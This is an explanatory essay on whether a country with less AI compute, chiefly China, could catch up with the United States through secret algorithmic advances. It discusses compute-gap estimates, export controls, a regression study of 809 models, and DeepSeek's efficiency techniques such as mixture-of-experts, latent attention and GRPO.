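# Could a country with less AI compute catch up through secret algorithmic breakthroughs?

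## The compute gap and what catching up would mean

Developers build AI models from computing power, algorithms and data, which Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* calls the "AI triad". Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these for a government to restrict, because it comes from physical chips that few companies can make. The best ones come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the US government has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China, as the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains. American AI companies now have several times as much compute as Chinese ones.

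A country in China's position can try to get more chips, but it can also look for algorithms that get more out of each chip and try to keep them secret. If that worked, a large hardware lead and the export controls that protect it would matter much less than they seem to.

### What AI developers use compute for

Training is the long calculation that uses data to set a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Experts cited in the study think the number used for training could reach the millions by 2030.

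Developers also spend compute on experiments. Researchers test new model structures and data mixes on small models, take the promising ideas to larger ones, and drop most of what they try. Liang Wenfeng ran a hedge fund before founding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, and in 2023 he said the fund had accumulated computing power to run bigger experiments. The fund went from a single chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Liang was talking about models of financial markets, but AI researchers want spare chips for the same reason.

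Running a finished model, called inference, takes compute every time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this is a large part of what makes compute strategic, because the country with more of it can put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its military. That country can also set more AI systems to work on AI research and run more experiments at once.

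An algorithm can save compute in one of these uses but not in the others. For example, serving customers with less compute frees chips for other work but does not by itself improve the model.

### Effective compute

An algorithm is a procedure for carrying out a calculation. In AI the word covers the structure of a model, the way developers train it and the way it works through a problem, and people who measure progress in algorithms usually count better training data as well. One algorithm is more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute. Multiplying physical compute by efficiency gives effective compute:

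E = C × A

Here C is the physical compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to some baseline. Take a leader with ten times as many chips as a follower, and a follower whose algorithms are ten times as efficient:

- Leader: C = 10, A = 1, so E = 10
- Follower: C = 1, A = 10, so E = 10

The two are then level, but if the leader has meanwhile made a threefold improvement of its own, the follower needs an A of 30. If the leader instead copies the follower's method, the leader's E rises to 100 while the follower's stays at 10. So the follower needs a gain that the leader has neither found nor copied. Algorithms improve every year on both sides (researchers disagree about how fast), but improvements that both sides share don't change the ratio between them.

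The formula is an accounting tool that simplifies in two ways. It gives A a single value, although the same method may help training a great deal and inference hardly at all. It also treats A as independent of C, although some methods produce larger gains when a developer uses more compute. The leader therefore benefits more than the follower from the same scale-dependent improvement.

### The gap at the end of 2026

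Counting chips would be misleading because some are much faster than others. Analysts therefore convert a mixed stock into equivalents of a single model, such as the Nvidia B300. A stock's size in B300 equivalents is the number of B300s that would match its total processing speed.

Recent estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about 7 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Parrack put it at 9 to 1 in October 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives roughly 10 to 1, defining a country's compute as its stock of processors weighted by how effective each one is. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimates about 7 to 1 and puts Chinese models only six to nine months behind American ones. These estimates probably share much of their underlying data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

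These ratios compare whole countries, but each country's chips are divided among many companies. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when America could not. If America had nine times as much compute as China, a project with all of China's compute would match an American company with a ninth of America's. An American company with a third would have three times as much as the Chinese project. If both countries pooled their compute, the ratio would again be 9 to 1.

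### Why the ratio depends on what one counts

Chips can sit in one country and work for a company from another. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was able to use more than 2,000 of these chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary, which rented them from the British company Nscale. Those chips count as Norway's compute if we go by location, but as China's if we go by user.

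American companies have data centres abroad too, so counting compute by company instead of by location adds chips to both countries' totals, and it is not obvious in advance whether the ratio will rise or fall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which collects the research institute's estimates, puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By location, the ratio is therefore about 7 to 1.

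Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, mixes the two by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. On that measure the gap in 2027 would be about 6 to 1, or 12 to 1 if Washington strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and overseas rentals and withdrew the export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. Half the compute Chinese firms could otherwise use that year therefore depends on decisions in Washington. A US rule from November 2026 has already closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centres.

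Smuggling makes even the number of chips in China uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. If the estimate for the other two thirds is right, going from the bottom of the smuggling range to the top raises China's total from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million, enough to shrink a tenfold compute gap to less than sixfold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) measures smuggling in electric power and finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

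Whether two chips are equal depends on both their processing speed, the number of operations they can carry out each second, and their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch data to operate on. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, the B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second in its fastest number format and moves 8 terabytes a second from memory. Training tends to be limited by processing speed, but inference is often limited by memory bandwidth because the chip has to read through much of the model again for each new piece of text.

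An older chip with good memory can therefore come close to a newer one at inference while falling well behind it in training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, with the older H200. It found near parity on many inference workloads, but a Blackwell advantage of up to five times on the workloads that suit it best and 1.5 times in training. A Chinese developer with enough H200s could then build a training cluster to match an American one for about 50% more money. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman track processing power and data transfer separately for this reason. They find that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on both, though major bottlenecks remain.

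Even a chip's processing speed depends on the number format, because chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer bits. The B300 is one and a half times as fast as the B200 in a four-bit format, but the two are equally fast in the eight-bit and sixteen-bit formats. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway are therefore equivalent to about 1,300 B300s in the four-bit format and 2,000 in the other two.

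The ratio is still meaningful, since most reasonable ways of counting put it between 6 and 12 to 1. But anyone who claims that a breakthrough "closes the gap" should specify which gap they mean.

### How many chips China can make

China is much further behind in producing AI chips than in its existing stock of them. Feith, in a piece on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents in 2026. That is about 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

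Estimates that compare Huawei with Nvidia alone are slightly higher. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and names high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the main bottleneck. Without foreign supplies of this memory, the figure could be around 1% by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in the first year and four million in the second, which it describes as very generous.

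The gap between the US and China is much smaller in compute stock than in chip production because Chinese developers mostly buy, rent or otherwise obtain American chips. Blablová and Rahman point out that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. If Chinese developers lost access to these chips, the gap in stock would gradually widen towards the gap in production, and better algorithms would have to make up for far more.

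### Four meanings of "catching up"

People who argue about whether China can catch up often mean different things by "catching up," and each would require a very different efficiency gain.

The least demanding form of catching up is to reach a level that the leader passed some time ago. This requires no algorithmic gain that the leader lacks. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's chips and its stock grew at that rate, it would have the leader's present compute in about two years. It would match the leader's present effective compute sooner, because its algorithms would also be improving. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals American methods and models and stays three to six months behind through 2028. It catches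 up continually in this sense, but it never closes the gap.

A country with less compute matches the frontier at one moment if its new model is as good as the best in existence. It can do this with a secret algorithmic advantage smaller than the full compute gap, because it can devote an unusually large share of its chips to one training run. That leaves fewer chips for experiments and for serving users, so its next model will probably be weaker.

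Overtaking means having the best model by a margin that rivals would notice. If both sides divide their chips among training, experiments and inference in the same way, the country with less compute needs an algorithmic efficiency gain that its rival lacks and that is larger than the compute ratio. On Parrack's figure for the two countries, that gain would have to be more than ninefold.

To stay level, the follower has to hold such a gain for as long as the compute gap lasts, and enlarge it if the gap widens. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the gap ranges from 3 to 1, if Washington permits regulated rentals and Chinese chip production grows well, to 17 to 1, if enforcement is strict and growth is weak. One discovery might offset a 3 to 1 gap for years. At 17 to 1, a country that had matched the frontier in 2027 with a twelvefold gain would fall behind again without a further one, even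 if nobody copied the first.

### What there is to keep secret

A breakthrough also involves more than one secret. A developer may hide that it has made one. If that becomes known, it may still hide the method. If the method leaks, its staff may still keep the know-how to make it work, including which settings matter, what goes wrong at large scale, and which obvious variations have already failed. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and never fully write down.

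How much a leak helps a rival depends on what the rival gets. A rival that learns only that a tenfold gain is possible still has to find the method, but it knows the search is worthwhile. A rival with a description of the method can start building at once, though it may spend months getting it to work. A rival that hires the people who built it can skip much of that work.

Stealing a finished model is different from making the breakthrough behind it. The thief can run the model but doesn't necessarily learn how to make the next one.

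Noema expects the movement of talent, industrial espionage and open-source releases to narrow the gap in algorithms between Western and Chinese firms. These channels can also carry ideas from China to America, so a Chinese breakthrough would have to stay secret despite them. Catching up this way therefore depends on whether a gain in algorithms can make up for a shortfall in compute, and whether the country that finds it can keep it from the other side.

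## The view that the side with more compute stays ahead

People who expect the United States to stay ahead of China point out that improvements both sides share leave the ratio of their effective compute unchanged. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts it, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". To close that gap, the trailing side would need large improvements that help it much more than the leader and that the leader does not copy.

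Algorithmic progress that both sides share can still make the follower appear to catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) divides the result of better algorithms into an access effect, which lets more developers afford a model with a given capability, and a performance effect, which gives every developer a better model for the same money. Suppose a capability takes 100 units of effective compute, the leader has 50 and the follower has 5, and shared improvements double both amounts every year. The leader reaches the capability after one year, and the follower reaches it a little over three years later, when the leader has 1,000 units. Anyone who tracked only that capability would conclude that the follower had caught up, although the leader had ten times as much effective compute throughout.

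This is arithmetic, so the real dispute is over whether improvements help both sides equally.

### Three ways to get more out of fewer chips

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay is about developers, many of them Chinese, with roughly a tenth of the compute of those at the frontier. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spent together. A developer with less compute can discover better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models.

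A follower can copy a rival or train on its outputs only after the rival has made the advance. To pass the leader, the follower therefore has to discover better methods itself, although copying well leaves it a smaller gap to close.

Developers can copy a breakthrough quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, knowing only the outline of the design. The team's version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the compute. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and several other developers built their own within months.

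Epoch AI still doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders can also copy followers, especially followers that publish their models. If academics could nearly rebuild AlphaFold 2 from an outline, a well-funded American developer could probably do the same with a secret Chinese method once it knew roughly how the method worked.

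Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, seems more promising to Epoch AI, which guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best models to itself or selling them only to selected customers.

### Why the follower may not innovate faster

It is reasonable to think that a shortage of compute encourages invention. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error with less compute. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while one with a huge training run has more to lose if an idea fails and may stick to methods that work.

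Comments by two leading Chinese researchers suggest that the country's AI developers do little high-risk research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) covered a January conference in Beijing at which Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of his side's compute. That leaves little for research that may come to nothing. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic about China's prospects than the other speakers, but even he said that Chinese developers, though they excel at getting as much as possible out of few chips, lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

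Epoch AI thinks developers with more compute innovate at least as fast as those with less, partly because testing new methods takes compute. Some of the best methods also bring larger gains at larger scale, so they help the leader most. One example is the Transformer, the model structure behind today's language models. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for purchasing power. The AI Futures Project expects compute to decide the outcome even if China comes to have two to four times as much research talent as America.

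Another argument for this view is that Google and OpenAI developed modern language models based on the Transformer, the scaling laws that predict how performance rises with compute, and reasoning models.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Google and OpenAI had exceptional researchers as well as chips, so we can't tell from their successes which mattered more. Any list of famous inventions would also leave out methods that their inventors kept secret. And some discoveries may need few chips. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), published in July, contains extracts from a leaked record of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang said at the meeting that research on chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, takes very few chips and depends on ideas.

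Epoch AI accepts that compute may not have been necessary for these inventions, and does not rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could make up for having less compute. This exception is important because Epoch's argument is mainly about which side innovates faster on average, which is little help in predicting who will make one rare discovery.

### Evidence from 809 models

If compute decides who leads, training compute should explain most of the differences between the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper defines "secret sauce" as anything that lets one developer consistently get more performance than others from the same compute.

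They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + period + developer + ε

Here y is the score and c is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures the secret sauce. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

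The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%. A tenfold gap in compute therefore looks much smaller when both sides score high, even if the weaker side has not caught up at all.

Dividing a period or developer effect by β turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. For shared progress the effect is 0.69, and 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score. The other results are easiest to compare on the same scale:

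| What differs | Difference in compute or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| Shared methods, first period to last | 7.5 times |
| Most efficient developers compared with small developers | up to 61 times |
| Models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after allowing for developer and period | 41 times |
| Training compute of the top model, first period to last | about 5,000 times |

Growth in compute contributed far more than any other factor to the improvement in the top models. The top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Additional compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and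 88% of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80 to 90% at the frontier. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without better access to compute.

These shares apply only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains 14%, while nearly half is specific to the individual model.

### Why algorithms matter more below the frontier

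A developer can use an efficiency gain to build a better model with the same compute or an equally good model with less. Developers at the frontier want the better model, and they also add chips as fast as they can buy them, so efficiency is a small part of their total gain. For a developer that only wants to match an older model, efficiency can provide most of the improvement it needs.

Mertens and colleagues tracked the compute needed to score 15%, a level models had already passed by January 2023. That requirement fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold among all developers. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. Small models also take little compute to train, so a developer can try many versions.

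However, some of this saving depends on larger models. The 50-fold figure compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron matches only this last stage, so it leaves out the compute used to train the original. A country short of chips can use such methods to reach a level that someone has already passed, but not to surpass the best model it can learn from.

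### How much the study can settle

The 5,000-fold growth in compute has limited relevance to China because it took place over about two years, while the compute gap between the two countries is around tenfold. An efficiency advantage of 41 or 61 times would more than offset that gap if a Chinese developer could achieve it at the frontier and keep it to itself.

The study doesn't show whether that is possible. The largest developer effects belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, whose figures depend heavily on small models. OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error of its effect is almost as large as the effect. The estimates also don't divide neatly by country. Converted into compute, they suggest that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen and 01.AI are about 2, 7 and 23 times as efficient as small developers, and the American developers Meta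 and Google about 5 and 6 times.

The compute figures are also uncertain, because leading companies rarely publish them. Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models, including GPT-4.5. When they left these estimates out, compute was still the largest source of improvement at the frontier, but the top model became DeepSeek-V3 and the growth in frontier compute fell from 5,000-fold to about 80-fold.

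Mertens and colleagues may have overestimated the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. They put it at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3, is only 4 × 10²⁴. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and the formula for training compute gives the higher figure if all of them are counted. If the study counted them all, it overstates V3's compute by a factor of around sixteen and makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was. This may be part of the reason DeepSeek has the lowest estimated efficiency of the ten major developers.

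The choice of test matters less. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute still explained about three quarters of performance at the frontier. But shared progress rose to 11-fold, and the spread between individual models rose to 186-fold. Some developers had probably trained their models specifically for mathematics.

A more serious limitation is that the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use a lot of compute while answering that training compute figures don't include. When Mertens and colleagues added back the ten reasoning models they had excluded, including o1, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. Reasoning has since become standard in leading models, so the share that compute explains may now be lower than 80 to 90%.

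The developer effects include better algorithms, better data, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and the use of stronger models as teachers, so a secret algorithm could account for only part of a 61-fold advantage. The estimated effect of compute can also include gains from algorithms. If a new method made it worthwhile to train much larger models, most of the benefit would appear in the regression as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the return on compute had risen over time and found no significant change, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

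The study is good evidence that nobody reached the frontier in those years without enormous compute, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute made a major discovery.

### Who holds this view, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) states this view strongly, calling algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. Anthropic expects this feedback to strengthen as AI models do more of the research themselves, so that a lead in compute also produces a lead in algorithms.

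How quickly it would grow is uncertain. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. It would still add up over several years if the follower couldn't steal or copy the results.

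Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with a growing lead. In the second, it doesn't, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, mainly because China uses American chips and the outputs of American models. Neither scenario includes a Chinese algorithmic breakthrough that America fails to match, so Anthropic largely assumes this won't happen rather than testing whether it could.

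Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese developers, and it asks the government to restrict their access to chips, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. All three would help its business. Its argument about compute could still be correct, but evidence from people who don't sell AI models deserves more weight. The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion about compute, even though it would prefer both countries to stop racing.

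Lennart Heim, who led the compute team at a RAND Corporation policy centre, defends a more modest version. His *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably equal American ones that year. RAND's reprint, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but can't make many products or sell them in large numbers. On this view, China could match the best American model and still use far less AI in its economy, run fewer experiments and have fewer companies at the frontier.

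Heim's prediction seems to have overestimated China, since a year later Anthropic still put American models at least several months ahead. But the distinction is useful, because a secret algorithm that helped only with training could produce the one excellent model and leave the rest of the disadvantage in place.

Some of the most telling support for this view comes from China. At the Beijing conference, Lin said that American developers had between ten and a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. eWeek reported that speakers gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Yao disagreed and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese by then, as had happened in electric vehicles. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that in July Liang put China 6 to 18 months behind and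 blamed limited compute, not a lack of talent. The extracts from 凤凰网科技 put the gap at 12 to 18 months and describe DeepSeek as chasing its American rivals with a twentieth of their compute.

These speakers have interests too. Liang was talking to investors, and a founder who needs money for chips has good reason to call chips the bottleneck. But saying so in public suggests that American export controls work, which is awkward for a Chinese executive. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media.

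Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, went further than most and said the gap might be widening. His reason was that American companies have many unreleased models. If he is right, comparisons between public models understate the American lead, and a Chinese developer with a secret breakthrough could not be sure how large a gap it had to close.

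## The view that better algorithms can make up for fewer chips

Some argue that a shortage of chips leads Chinese developers to find efficiency gains that rivals with more chips overlook. Others think a new kind of AI will replace today's models and need far less compute, so a lead in chips would matter much less.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that scarcity encourages efficiency, describing Chinese developers as "hyperfocused" on getting more out of limited compute and memory. It says distillation from American models may explain some of their success, but probably not most of it. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) adds that Chinese companies have less capital and that domestic customers are reluctant to pay for software. It quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that export controls gave Chinese companies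 "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. But Huang wanted to sell chips to those companies, and he was warning mainly about Chinese competition in chips. DeepSeek's technical papers are better evidence because they explain where the savings come from.

### Mixture-of-experts

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The other experts don't run for that token, so the model can store a lot of knowledge without using all of it at every step.

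DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for each token, would have needed 18 times as many. This ratio overstates the saving, because the dense model would probably also have been better.

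A fairer comparison is between V3 and a dense model of similar ability, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for training at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Total chip time differs by a similar factor, with 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and 30.8 million for Llama. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse.

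In this design, if the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek therefore lowers an expert's score slightly when it is overused and raises it slightly when it is underused. Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts. This was especially hard for DeepSeek because it trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while the data travelled, which is a clear case of a hardware restriction leading to a better method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a refined version of this technique makes inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a strong baseline, and that DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

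The tenfold saving is relative to Llama 3.1, not to American models in general. Google researchers published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Meta chose not to use the design for Llama 3.1. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't say how much more efficient V3 was than those.

### Latent and sparse attention

A language model produces each new token by drawing on the earlier tokens that matter, a process called attention. Each earlier token has a key, which is used to measure the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the information to draw on. The model stores these keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read from it for every new token, which is one reason memory often limits inference.

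Attention runs through many parallel "heads", each of which normally has its own keys and values. Multi-head latent attention stores one short list of numbers for all of them and reconstructs the keys and values from it:

- c = W₁ × h (compress the token's internal representation h, and store c)
- k = W₂ × c and v = W₃ × c (recover the keys and values)

The model learns the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ during training. Storing a key and a value of 128 numbers each for all 128 of V3's heads would take 32,768 numbers per layer. V3 stores 576 instead, which at two bytes per number cuts the cache across its 61 layers from about 4 megabytes per token to 70 kilobytes. The advantage over actual rivals was smaller, because other developers had already found less drastic ways to shrink the cache. Zhao and colleagues give 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B.

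Latent attention makes each entry smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, four into one according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. A lightweight component called an indexer then scores the merged entries, and the model runs full attention only on the highest-scoring ones. It also keeps uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, where detail matters most. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and skip the selection.

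The largest version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. With a text of one million tokens, it needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

DeepSeek went further in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash. Its main network has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes. Several layers now share the same cache entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. A million-token text therefore needs about 0.9 gigabytes of cache. The first model would have needed 389 gigabytes, which is more than a B300 can hold.

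These are mostly savings in inference, but V4.1-Flash also took less compute to train than V4-Pro. Before the final stages of training, it was roughly as good as V4-Pro. The usual formula gives about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training V4.1-Flash and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, so within a year DeepSeek more than halved the compute it needed to reach that quality. It attributes part of this gain to better training data.

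DeepSeek also claims that V4.1-Flash matches the best closed models on most benchmarks, though it admits a gap on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that early outside tests suggested good performance for the price but not "a clean intelligence lead".

### Low-precision training

Storing each number in eight bits instead of sixteen halves the memory needed and roughly doubles the operations a chip can do each second. Rounding errors can build up over a long training run, so developers keep the most sensitive calculations in a more precise format. DeepSeek says it was the first to show, with V3, that eight-bit training works for an extremely large model.

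V4 stores its experts as four-bit numbers. DeepSeek simulates the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model learns to cope with it. The four-bit format saves memory, but it doesn't yet save much time, because current chips multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. V4.1-Flash also uses four bits for most of its cache, and Brookings reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has trained a reasoning model to run in a four-bit format.

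The country with the newest chips may gain the most from better algorithms. For example, a method that moved more of the calculation into a four-bit format would favour the country that can buy B300 chips, because that format is where the B300 has its speed advantage.

### GRPO

Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a score and has its parameters adjusted to make good answers more likely. Whether an answer counts as good depends on how its score compares with the expected score. The older method, PPO, trains a separate value model to predict the expected score, and this value model is often as large as the reasoning model itself.

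GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards the right answer and mildly away from the others. If all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

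*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with GRPO, the trainer has to hold two copies of the model in memory instead of the three needed for PPO. It adds that GRPO often uses many more answers per question. Generating them takes inference compute, so the saving in total compute is smaller than the saving in memory.

### What the $5.6 million left out

V3 became famous for having cost less than $6 million to train. DeepSeek's own breakdown is as follows:

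| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training for answers and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid for its 2,048 chips. DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of one of its R1 reasoning models, whose training isn't in the table.

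So $5.6 million is roughly what a rival would pay to follow the recipe once someone else had worked it out. The developer that found it also had to pay for the failed experiments, so the figure is little evidence of whether a country short of chips can make such discoveries.

DeepSeek's V3 was consistent with the known relationship between model size, data and training compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied existing formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

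Some other cost comparisons are more misleading because they set a new model against an old one, and matching an old model gets cheaper for everyone over time. For example, Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, reports that the Chinese company 01.AI said it trained its Yi-Lightning model for $3 million, against an estimated $80 to $100 million for GPT-4, which was about two years older.

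### When both sides have the method

Even if scarcity produces better methods, DeepSeek has published the ones described here. Anyone can download V4.1-Flash and read how it works, including American developers with far more chips. If both sides use the same saving, the ratio of their effective compute doesn't change. DeepSeek also doesn't treat efficiency as a substitute for scale, and calls V4.1-Flash a "new starting point for our continued scaling efforts".

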